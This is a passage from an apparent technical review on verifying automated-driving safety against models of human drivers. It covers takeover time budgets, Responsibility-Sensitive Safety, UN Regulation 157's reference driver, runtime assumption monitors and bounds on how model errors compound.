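In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) used a driving simulator at Delft to find out how large the buffer should be. The car drove each of the 57 participants along a two-lane motorway at 100 kilometres an hour. Seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash site, it beeped three times and displayed a request to take over. The driver then had to change lanes to get past.

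Each participant did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three difficulty levels of a memory task. In the task, they watched a box move around a screen and pressed a button when its position matched the current one, the previous one or the one before that, depending on the level.

Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. The memory task had a smaller effect. Drivers with buffers of five to six seconds performed best, and six seconds was hardly better than five.

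That result does not show what would happen if slow drivers received more time. Every request came seven seconds ahead, so only drivers who took over within one or two seconds had a buffer of five or six. People who respond that quickly may be better at taking over regardless of the buffer. Testing the buffer's effect would require varying the time budget independently of how quickly drivers respond.

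After each takeover, the researchers also asked participants how much more or less time they would have liked. They used the answers to derive an adaptive rule that sets the time budget by predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The mean absolute difference from the drivers' preferred budgets was 13% lower with this rule than with a fixed budget of seven seconds.

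The improvement is hard to interpret because the drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, and Liang and colleagues did not report how well a longer fixed budget would have matched the drivers' preferences. The rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. None of the participants drove with the adaptive budgets.

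An adaptive rule also depends on how well the car can predict its driver. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict takeover time, using 466 takeovers from a Delft experiment with the same design. Models that used only the driver's characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style, had a typical error (root mean square) of 1.31 seconds. Adding measures of the driver's attention and of how capable the driver felt of handling the task reduced the error to 1.12 seconds.

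Some of those added measures came from questionnaires that participants filled in after the takeover, so a car could not use them to decide when to ask the driver to take over. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.31 seconds, covering 99.9% of drivers takes an extra 4.0 seconds. That would leave 1.3 seconds of the 5.30-second buffer to avoid the danger, and less if the distribution is right-skewed.

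### The first seconds after a takeover

A driver can take over quickly and still crash. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens just after the takeover. Their 41 participants, aged 20 to 35, sat in a real car's cockpit surrounded by a projected motorway. At 100 kilometres an hour, they approached roadworks blocking their lane. They had to take over by pressing the brake, then move to the right.

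The researchers varied the warning time (4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds), the wording and sound of the request, and what the participant was doing beforehand (watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading a book). Each participant completed 32 takeovers, for a total of 1,312. Sun and colleagues analysed 200 collisions, which they reported as 57.3% of all collisions. This implies about 349 collisions, so more than a quarter of the takeovers ended in a collision, compared with none in the Delft experiment.

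The traffic may explain part of the difference. The surrounding vehicles drove at 80 kilometres an hour with time gaps of 1.75 to 2.25 seconds, or roughly 20 to 26 vehicles per kilometre in each lane, so even the lightest traffic was at least as dense as the heaviest in Delft. Some of the warnings were also shorter.

Sun and colleagues model the driver as boundedly rational, which means that she tries to drive well but has limited perception, attention and speed. They trained a simulated driver by reinforcement learning and gave it three limitations:

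- It misjudges distances, and the error grows with distance up to a maximum.
- It gives extra weight to objects that approach quickly, a tendency called looming aversion.
- Its actions take effect only after a delay of up to two seconds.

For a vehicle at distance r, the standard deviation of the error in judging distance is

σ(r) = min(√(σ₀² + (kr)²), σ_max)

where σ₀ is the error at close range, k sets how fast it grows and σ_max is its maximum.

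The values that describe a particular driver can change from moment to moment, so the software estimates them with a particle filter. It keeps 20 candidate sets of values and simulates the last half-second of driving with each. It gives more weight to the candidates whose simulated paths were closest to the actual path. It uses the resulting estimate to simulate the next three seconds and issues a warning if it predicts a collision.

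The table shows the share of the 200 collisions that each model predicted far enough ahead:

| Model | At least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive model with human limitations | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated driver without these limitations | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Every vehicle keeps its speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

The adaptive model predicts more of the collisions, but this test used only takeovers that ended in a collision, so a program that always issued a warning would score 100% in every column. To judge whether the warnings are useful, engineers would also need to know how often the model predicts a collision in takeovers that end safely.

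Sun and colleagues also checked whether the estimated limitations reflect what happens in the driver's mind. Periods with unusually high estimates of perceptual error usually overlapped with unusual eye movements. However, any overlap counted as a match, and one measure classified 35% of each session as unusual by definition, so chance could explain many of the matches. About half of the periods with unusual eye movements had no counterpart in the model.

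A driver can respond quickly to a takeover request and still crash. In one takeover with an eight-second warning, the driver braked after about one second, 190 metres before the roadworks. By the measures above, this was an excellent takeover with a long buffer. The driver then changed lanes and, 9.4 seconds after taking control, collided with a vehicle approaching from behind. The model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds in advance. That may be too little time for a driver who is reading to take over, but it could be enough for the car to brake or delay the lane change.

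### Handing over or stopping

Li and colleagues argue for keeping a person available because a fully automatic controller may not exist for a given specification. The environment may be able to make every controller violate the specification, as car C does, or the sensors' range may be too short. Constant manual driving would burden the person too much, so they prefer a system that needs her only occasionally.

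The argument for a safe stop is that the driver may not respond. A car travelling at 30 metres a second that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, stops in ten seconds and 150 metres. If it starts braking when it calls the driver, it can stop by itself within the 180 metres of foresight from the earlier example, with 30 metres to spare. If it first waits six seconds without slowing, it needs 330 metres.

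In a car that can always stop safely, a slow response does not cause a crash, and T determines how often the car stops unnecessarily. Under the lognormal distribution above, about 16% of the older readers would not have taken over within six seconds. Stopping for each of them would be a nuisance, but a designer could set T from ordinary experiments, without having to estimate the response time of the slowest driver in 1,000.

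Stopping has its own risks, especially in a motorway lane where the next driver may not expect it. Suppose one takeover in 1,000 is late and one automatic stop in 100 fails. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 requests, but more often if heavy rain makes both more likely. A stop also leaves the task unfinished. If car A stops when it loses sight of B, it may avoid a collision, but a person still has to find B again.

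The time budget also affects who is responsible for a crash. Liang and colleagues point out that it contains assumptions about what the driver can do. If the budget is too short, the design may cause a crash even though the driver is nominally in control. If it is very generous, the manufacturer can blame the driver for not responding, but the driver can reply that the early requests encouraged complacency.

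A safe stop protects people from a driver who responds too late, but not from one who takes control promptly and makes a mistake, as in the collision during the lane change. To prevent such a collision, the car would have to restrict or override the driver's commands. Li and colleagues consider overriding unsafe because the car's model of its environment is incomplete and the driver may be reacting to something it omits. If the car may not override the driver, a proof that covers what happens after the handover must assume something about what the driver will do.

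## Specifying what may be assumed about people

A condition such as "the driver responds in time if she is attentive" is useful in a proof only if someone can tell when it holds. A car cannot observe many of the things that matter about people, and some of the words used to describe these things have no exact meaning.

### Measurable substitutes for attention

No sensor measures attention directly, so engineers use a proxy, as the Berkeley researchers did with the position of the driver's arms. Hands on the steering wheel are easy to detect, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. Eye-tracking cameras measure attention more closely. A review for the European Commission lists several measures, including "percentage road centre", the share of a minute in which the driver's gaze stays within 8 degrees of the centre of the road. Others include the number of glances away from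 the road and their total duration.

Some inattentive drivers pass each of these tests. At a distance of 50 metres, 8 degrees covers 7 metres on either side of the centre, so a driver staring at a shop window may count as watching the road. A driver who scores 80% over a minute may have looked away for 12 seconds without a break, travelling 360 metres at 30 metres a second.

Regulators face the same problem. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, keeps the driver responsible and requires them to monitor the road at all times. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, warned that drivers using such systems are more likely to be distracted and argued that the car should react sooner when they are. For automated driving, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal to define the zones where a user should be looking: three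 mirrors, two side windows, the windscreen and the instruments. Looking at one zone might be enough in some situations.

When an engineer replaces "attentive" with "gaze on the road", the proof is about drivers' gaze rather than their attention. Suppose that 10% of drivers are inattentive, and that the camera classifies 95% of attentive drivers and 20% of inattentive ones as attentive. Then 2.3% of the drivers classified as attentive are inattentive. If the human model gives everyone classified as attentive the reactions of an attentive driver, it is wrong about that 2.3%, and the proof does not reveal the error.

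### Words without a sharp boundary

Without a definition of "ready to take over", two engineers could watch the same perfect recording of a driver with open eyes, folded arms and a film playing, and disagree about whether she was ready. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, defines a driver as available if at least two criteria, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have confirmed it within the last 30 seconds. A computer can check these criteria, but they show only that the driver is awake, and she may still be unable to steer around a lorry.

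"Careful" is even harder to specify. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, separate traffic law, which is largely testable, from norms such as courtesy and predictability, which they consider harder to specify formally. Temporal logic can express "whenever a vehicle signals to merge, leave it a gap within five seconds". But a car following this rule beside a queue would let in every vehicle, which courteous drivers don't do. Adding "unless it has just let someone in" leads to further exceptions for buses, ambulances and blocked lanes.

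### One guarantee under three assumptions

A quantity that everyone can measure, such as a pedestrian's speed, still needs a limit. Consider this guarantee: if no pedestrian moves faster than v, the car never hits one while it is moving. Suppose that pedestrians stand all along a pavement, 3 metres from the car's path, and that any number of them may step out at any moment. The car starts braking after 0.5 seconds and slows at 8 metres per second squared. It has to stop before the first pedestrian can reach its path, so its speed u must satisfy

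0.5 + u/8 ≤ 3/v

| Assumed top speed of pedestrians | Time to reach the car's path | Highest speed with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 2 s | 12 m/s (43 km/h) |
| 3 m/s (jogging) | 1 s | 4 m/s (14 km/h) |
| 6 m/s (running) | 0.5 s | 0 |

All three proofs are correct. The first allows normal city driving, but it doesn't cover streets where someone might run for a bus, which is nearly every street. The second requires the car to drive slower than a bicycle, even though it also excludes people who run. The third covers almost everyone, but it holds only for a controller that never moves the car.

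The modeller could set a separate maximum speed for each kind of pedestrian, such as 1.5 metres a second for an adult who is looking at the car and 6 for a child with a ball. The car would then drive slowly only where it needs to. But it would have to recognise who is looking and who is about to run, so the approach would again depend on hidden variables.

UN Regulation 157 also limits the pedestrian speeds that the car must handle. In its original version, the car has to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in clear view at up to 5 kilometres an hour (1.4 metres a second), which is a brisk walk. This limit is easier to defend here than it would be on a city street, because the system may operate only on roads where pedestrians are prohibited.

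### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They accepted that no car can avoid every collision whatever other people do. RSS instead requires that the car never cause one, and expresses the duties of a responsible driver as formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

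d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max from the start. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

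Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car starts at least this far back and brakes as required when the gap shrinks to the limit, it cannot hit the front car, provided the front car never brakes harder than b_max.

The main criticism of the theory is that its results depend on numbers it doesn't supply. If the rear car always brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 26 metres. If a person has to brake and takes 2.5 seconds to respond, it rises to 109 metres. When the designer chooses cautious values, other drivers keep cutting into the gap, and each time the distance becomes unsafe again. Bolder values let the car fit into traffic, but the proof then covers less of what happens there.

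Even a cautious b_max leaves some crashes out. If the front car runs into a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once. The rear car, 56.5 metres behind, covers 21 metres before braking, leaving 35.5 metres to stop. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it hits the wreck at 14 metres per second. The rear car is not at fault under RSS, which may matter in court, but its passengers can still be hurt.

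IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists, for a set of common scenarios, the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that a safety model has to take into account, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. It leaves the numerical limits to developers and regulators. The list prevents a developer from leaving out sideways movement unnoticed. But a pedestrian running at 6 metres a second is surely foreseeable outside a school, and no moving car can meet the guarantee above if it has to allow for one. "Reasonably foreseeable" therefore has to exclude some things that people are known to do, and the standard doesn't specify which.

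### The reference driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 gives numerical values for what may be assumed about people. It took effect in 2021 for automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records that amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. The system must avoid the collisions that a competent and careful human driver could prevent, and the regulation describes a reference driver to determine which collisions these are.

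When another vehicle cuts in, the reference driver notices once it has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes begin to act. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared. If the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the other vehicle at 20, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking starts, 5.5 while it builds up and 3.9 afterwards, about 21 metres in total. A system therefore fails if it collides after a cut-in where the gap was more than 21 metres when the reference driver would have noticed, because the collision was preventable. A collision would be excusable if that gap was only 15 metres.

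This defines "careful" by calculation, but the result may not match how careful people drive. Researchers replayed 38 real near-crashes involving cut-ins, replacing the human drivers with the regulation's two reference drivers. One of the models generally braked later than the people had, and it crashed in three cases where they had not. An automated car could therefore match that reference driver and still do worse than ordinary motorists. The other model, added by a later amendment, also slows down gently in anticipation.

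The reference driver is already driving, so these reaction times do not apply to someone watching a film. For that person, the regulation instead requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after a transition demand (its term for a takeover request) before it begins to stop by itself, unless it has a severe failure. Under the lognormal distribution fitted earlier to older drivers who had been reading, about 1.2% would not have taken over within ten seconds. The introduction to the regulation, as reproduced by Lexploria, requires the car to be able to stop if the driver does not respond, and to switch off any built-in screen the driver is using for something other than driving as soon as the request begins.

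### What the new UN rules leave open

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They are not yet in force. According to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the text is a draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, that counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It would take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A parallel text falls under another treaty, to which the United States belongs. Countries that accept that text then start their own national procedures.

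According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules do not tie this standard to one reference driver, and a working document summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes treating the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, whether through a reference driver or another approach, and would have to allow for national differences. No approach would be preferred. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, lists what the January draft of the parallel text required of manufacturers, including a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after the cars are on the road.

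This flexibility makes sense, because a few formulas for motorway cut-ins cannot define careful driving in a city. However, two manufacturers can now prove that their cars match a careful driver while defining that driver differently, so anyone comparing the proofs has to compare the human models too. The guidance was still a draft at the start of May 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) indicates that its drafters expected to restructure and refine it for a meeting in September.

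### Mining rules from recordings

Engineers can infer the limits from data instead of asking a committee for them. This is called specification mining. The engineer writes a template such as "pedestrians always stay below c metres a second", and a program finds the smallest c that fits every recording. For more complicated templates, the program can search by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, as long as raising the number never makes the rule harder to satisfy. Sohani and colleagues fitted their driving norms near traffic lights in this way.

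A mined rule describes only the behaviour in the recordings. Suppose the rule gives pedestrians' maximum speed as 2.8 metres a second, the highest among 1,000 recorded pedestrians. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population, the chance that she is faster than all of them is 1 in 1,001. A car that passes 1,000 pedestrians a day would therefore encounter about one violation a day on average. Reducing the chance of a violation to one in a million takes about a million independent recordings.

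More recordings also make the rule weaker. Eventually one will include someone running at 6 metres a second, and a rule that fits every recording then prevents the car from moving. The engineer can discard the runner as an outlier to get a usable limit, but the proof then excludes a person who was actually recorded. A program cannot make this choice from the data alone, because the choice depends on what the car must be able to do.

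### Deriving the assumption from the system

In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) uses an algorithm to analyse the car and work out in which environments it is safe, instead of describing an environment first and checking whether the car is safe in it. He distinguishes uncertainty about parameter values, about how known objects behave, and about which objects and variables exist. Data can often resolve the first kind, so his method is meant for the other two.

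The true specification Φ* usually mentions things the car cannot observe, such as its distance from every object. The engineer therefore replaces it with a specification Φ that uses only the system's own state x, its sensor readings y and its outputs z. A sensor model contains every sequence of readings that the sensors could produce in some environment. Φ has to be strong enough that, in any environment that fits the sensor model, a system that satisfies Φ also satisfies Φ*. The problem is then to find an assumption Ψ(x, y, z) such that the system satisfies

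Ψ ⇒ Φ

A contradictory assumption would satisfy this formula trivially, because a contradiction implies anything. Seshia therefore wants the weakest assumption, the one that excludes as little as possible. The car must also be able to check the assumption while driving, preferably with effort that does not grow with the length of the trip. The assumption must fail well before Φ does, so that the car has time to react.

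His example is an automated car travelling at 20 metres a second past a slow line of five cars, A to E, in the next lane. Its lidar, a laser sensor, covers the whole scene, so Φ can require that the car hit no object it detects during the time it needs to stop. Seshia takes this as 2 seconds and 40 metres. The gap to the side is about 1 metre, which gives the assumption

(v_A < 1) and (v_B < 0.5)

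where v_A and v_B are the sideways speeds of the two nearest cars in metres a second. Cars C, D and E are beyond the braking distance, so they may do anything. The automated car recalculates the condition every few milliseconds. The assumption involves no theory of why people change lanes.

The stopping time should be 4 seconds, not 2, for a car that brakes evenly from 20 metres a second and stops in 40 metres. A vehicle near the end of the braking distance would then have to keep its sideways speed below 0.25 metres a second. Drivers often drift that fast within their own lane, so the corrected assumption would fail many times on an ordinary trip. The lidar is also idealised, whereas a real one cannot see a child behind a parked van.

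Seshia worked out this example by hand. His algorithm solves a simpler version in which the road consists of numbered squares, and it is the method that Li and colleagues used to time a handover. It cuts the graph of ways in which the environment can force a failure at least T steps before the failure. What he adds is to treat each cut as part of an environment model. Every arrow in the cut becomes a formula of the form

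G (a → not X b)

where a describes the present situation, b describes the next readings, and X means "in the next step". In the car-following example, each move that triggered a call to the driver becomes one such formula, which states that the environment does not make that move. The monitor is cheap because it has to remember only one step.

Seshia acknowledges that storing the whole graph does not scale to large models, that dividing the road into squares does not suit every problem, and that his sensor model is too simple. He expects realistic sensor models to be easier to build than environment models, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments.

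### Assumptions about what the car perceives

The same idea can deal with a neural network that nobody can specify. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A 24-layer network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

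The researchers removed the network and let the estimates take any value. An algorithm marked every state in which the aircraft breaks a limit, then worked backwards to find every estimate that leads to one. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption, which allows harmless mistakes. For example, in the state where the aircraft is far to one side and turned outwards, three of the nine possible estimates are safe. Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn the same way.

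With the coarsest division of positions, the assumption had 7 states and the model of the controller and aircraft had 99. With the finest, the counts were 301 and 92,709, and the assumption took 82 seconds to compute. A monitor this small can easily run on board. The model checker PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never breaks either limit with the monitor in place. To estimate how often the monitor would find a violation, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the network's measured errors on 11,108 images.

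One of their results, which also applies to hidden human variables, is that the less a monitor can observe, the stricter the assumption has to be. The assumption must rule out every sequence of readings that could occur in a dangerous state. The taxiing aircraft has only estimates of its position, so it needs a stricter assumption than it would if it knew its true position. Sometimes the assumption has to rule out every possible sequence. If a car detects only hands on the wheel, an attentive driver and a daydreaming one can produce identical readings. No condition on those readings can then guarantee that the driver will brake, so the designer needs another sensor or a car that is safe even if the driver doesn't brake.

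### When the warning comes too late

An assumption about present speed gives no warning of a sudden change, however fast the monitor is. In the lidar example, the driver's sideways speed is zero until she swerves, so the assumption holds until then. If she swerves at 1 metre a second, she crosses the gap in 1 second. The monitor reports the violation immediately, but the automated car needs at least 2 seconds to stop.

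Designers can require an earlier warning by choosing a larger T or by monitoring something that changes sooner, such as a turn signal or a front wheel that begins to point outwards. As with takeover requests, earlier signs are less reliable, so the car will slow down for many drivers who stay in their lane. Handing control to a person does not help at this stage, because most people need more than one second to take over.

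The car can also switch to what Seshia calls a degraded mode, in which it guarantees a weaker specification. If it can no longer promise to avoid a collision, it may still be able to limit the speed of impact. That depends on how it was driving before the violation. In the pedestrian example, suppose someone jogs into the road at 3 metres a second and reaches the car's path after one second:

| Car's speed before braking | Speed at impact |
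|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 8 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 4 m/s | 0 |

The car is already braking as hard as it can, so the monitor's report does not help. But if the designer lowers the car's speed from 12 to 8 metres a second, the speed at impact halves and the energy falls to a quarter, although neither speed guarantees that the car will avoid joggers. The designer can therefore prove that the car will not collide with anyone who walks, and that any impact with someone who jogs will be at 4 metres a second or less.

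Engineers can also learn about a street from each late report. If a fleet's monitors keep recording people running across the road outside one school, engineers can lower the vehicles' speed there or remove the street from the operational design domain (ODD).

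## From a proof about a model to a claim about real people

A model checker can calculate that a driver will take over within four seconds with probability 0.914, and that figure is exact for the model of the driver. Whether it holds for real drivers depends on how far their behaviour departs from the model at each step and how those departures add up.

### How a small error grows

The total variation between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For a list of next states, it equals 1 minus the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each state. Suppose a real distracted driver who hears a takeover request stays distracted, looks up or takes control with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, while the model has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The overlap is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the total variation is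 0.1.

Now suppose that the total variation is at most ε in every state. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the previous overlap. To see why, imagine running the real driver and the model side by side from the same state, with their random moves paired so that they agree as often as possible. As long as they are in the same state, they agree on the next one with probability at least 1 − ε. Both runs are therefore identical for H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. A crash can happen in one run and not the other only if the runs differ, so

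|P_real(crash) − P_model(crash)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H

With ε = 0.01 and 60 steps, the two probabilities can differ by up to 0.45:

| Error per step, ε | 10 steps | 60 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.453 | 0.998 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.451 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.058 |

The same bound applies to any requirement with a deadline of H steps. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this for Markov chains and give an example that reaches the bound exactly. In their example, one chain never enters the bad state, and the other enters it with probability ε in each step. A human model that leaves out falling asleep differs from a real person in the same way, so the worst case is realistic for safety work.

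### When the true error is much smaller

The bound assumes that every step's error shifts the outcome in the same direction by the largest possible amount. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead expresses the total error as an exact sum over the steps of a real run. Each step contributes only the amount by which its error changes the probability of the final outcome.

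In the takeover example, the model wrongly moves 0.1 of probability from looking up to staying distracted. The cost of that mistake is 0.1 times the chance that the real driver is still distracted, times the amount by which looking up improves the model's chance of a takeover before the deadline:

| Second | Chance of still being distracted | Improvement from looking up | Contribution to the error |
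|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.273 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.490 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.700 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The total error is 0.058, about a sixth of the bound of 0.344 for four steps. It stays small because the driver soon leaves the one state where the model is wrong, and because a driver who stays distracted for a second can still look up in the next. Bian and Abate also found an error well below their bound when they simplified a model of the weather. For the chance of two consecutive rainy days, the bound on the error was 0.003 and the actual error was 0.0004.

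Errors in position can also level off. For models without randomness, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the error after t steps by e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)), where e is the error added in each step and L is the most a step can multiply an existing error. If a driver steers back towards the lane centre so that any deviation shrinks to 80% of its size in each step, and the model adds 10 centimetres of error each time, the total error never exceeds half a metre. If each step instead increases the deviation by 10%, as it might in a skid, the bound after 60 steps is 303 metres.

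To use the general bound, an engineer needs a value for ε, but *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes total variation as hard to estimate directly. Keeping the error below 0.01 over 60 steps requires an ε below 0.00017. By Hoeffding's bound, confirming an ε that small would take more than 60 million independent observations of each state. Engineers must therefore rely on less direct evidence that their models resemble people.

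### Simulators and real roads

Zhang and colleagues found 129 takeover studies published by the end of 2018, and 96% of them used a simulator. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure, such as speed, if it gives the same values as the road. It has relative validity if it shows the same direction or relative size of an effect, such as drivers slowing down when distracted. Using simulator data to set the probabilities in a Markov chain requires absolute validity.

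Wynne and Beanland's *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 direct comparisons of simulated and real driving. In about half of the studies, the simulator achieved absolute or relative validity, and in a third the results were not valid. More realistic equipment did not reliably improve validity. The measures included speed, lane position and driving errors, so even a good result is only indirect evidence about how people take over from automation.

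Distraction matters most for the takeover model, and one study has directly compared distracted driving in a simulator and on the road. In *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015) had 16 people drive one route twice in each setting, finding their way with a paper map or a navigation device. The simulator achieved relative but not absolute validity, so it could support a claim that a distraction changes how people drive, but not a claim about how large the change is.

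It is unclear whether simulators overestimate or underestimate takeover times. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports shorter times in high-fidelity simulators than in simpler ones, and the manufacturers' road reports described earlier had shorter times than experiments did. But *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) warns that drivers may react more slowly on real roads, because they will have driven automatically for longer and will seldom receive a request. Some participants in its experiments could roughly predict when the request would come. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (Himmels, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) found little agreement on how to validate a simulator, so there is no standard test to resolve the question.

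The choice of volunteers adds another error. Sun and colleagues based their takeover model on 41 volunteers from one university, who had a mean age of 23 and an average of 3.6 years' driving experience. A proof based on that model doesn't cover a 70-year-old driver without further evidence.

### Takeovers recorded on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studies takeovers in real driving rather than in a simulator. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The cars had Level 2 systems, so drivers could take over whenever they wanted, without a request from the car. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off. It includes video of the road, along with data on the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel and the motion of the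 car and the vehicle ahead.

For their main analysis, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or behind another vehicle, excluding those made only to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of cases, though typically by only 0.08 seconds.

The danger often increased after the takeover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou counted a conflict as resolved once the car stopped closing or the time to collision returned to its earlier level. They estimated that conflicts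 lasted a median of 2.1 seconds and that about a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

These figures show a fault in the three-state model from the earlier examples, which treats the problem as over once the person is *in control*. A verifier who stops there misses the seconds when the gap is smallest. But the recordings do not prove that taking over made matters worse. People intervene because the gap is closing, so it might have kept closing anyway, and Wang and Zhou say they cannot tell what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

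The sample also has gaps. Many of the drives came from volunteers who use openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners install themselves. These volunteers are probably keener on the technology than most drivers. Some drivers contributed far more recordings than others. Because each recording starts from a takeover, the data cannot show how often drivers failed to take over when they should have, which is the probability a verifier most needs.

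### Drivers who change with use

A driver may behave differently in her hundredth hour with an automated car than in her first. If she has never had to take over, she has less reason to watch the road, and a human model fitted to new users will then overestimate how quickly she responds. Wang and Zhou cite several field studies of how drivers adapt to Level 2 systems. Laboratory experiments are usually too short to show this adaptation. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024), a simulator study of drivers returning to the wheel after texting, notes that its participants drove and texted only briefly and might behave differently over longer periods.

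A verified result can no longer hold after even a moderate change in the driver's habits. Suppose that after some months with the car, a distracted driver who hears a request stays distracted with probability 0.6, looks up with probability 0.35 and takes control with probability 0.05. The chance of a takeover within four seconds then falls from 0.914 to 0.758, although the car, its software and the proof are unchanged.

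Enlarging the uncertainty sets would cover this driver, but only if the modeller knows how much drivers' habits can change. To find out, researchers have to record the same people over months, and those people may adapt again if the car's warnings change.

### The average driver and the individual

Wang and Zhou also tested whether one formula can describe how different people brake. They fitted it to 822 takeovers in which the driver kept following the same vehicle:

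a = −3.21 v^0.74 s^(−0.22) Λ

Here a is the driver's target acceleration, v is the car's speed, s is the gap, and Λ is the closing speed divided by the gap. The formula uses the gap and closing speed from 0.34 seconds earlier. A driver travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a vehicle and closing at 5 metres per second, would brake at about 2.7 metres per second squared.

The researchers always tested the formula on drivers whose data they had not used to fit it. Over five seconds, the median error in the gap was 1.34 metres when the formula was given the true motion of the vehicle ahead, and 1.84 metres when it had to predict that motion too. The average driver is therefore a useful model of a stranger's braking. But half of all takeovers had errors larger than the median, and a safety requirement depends on the largest errors.

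In the 2020 study of inverse reinforcement learning described earlier, personal models had about a third less error on new driving than a general model. A car could improve on a general model by learning from its owner, but at first it has no data about her, and she may lend it to someone else.

Testing the individual in a simulator may not help either. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* (2020), thirty experienced drivers took a road test with an expert assessor and drove seven scenarios in each of two simulators. Results from the two simulators largely agreed, but they correlated little with how people drove on the road. Even on the road, drivers who made many errors of one kind did not reliably make many of another, so a human model with a single number for "skill" would not capture this difference.

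### Putting a margin on any prediction

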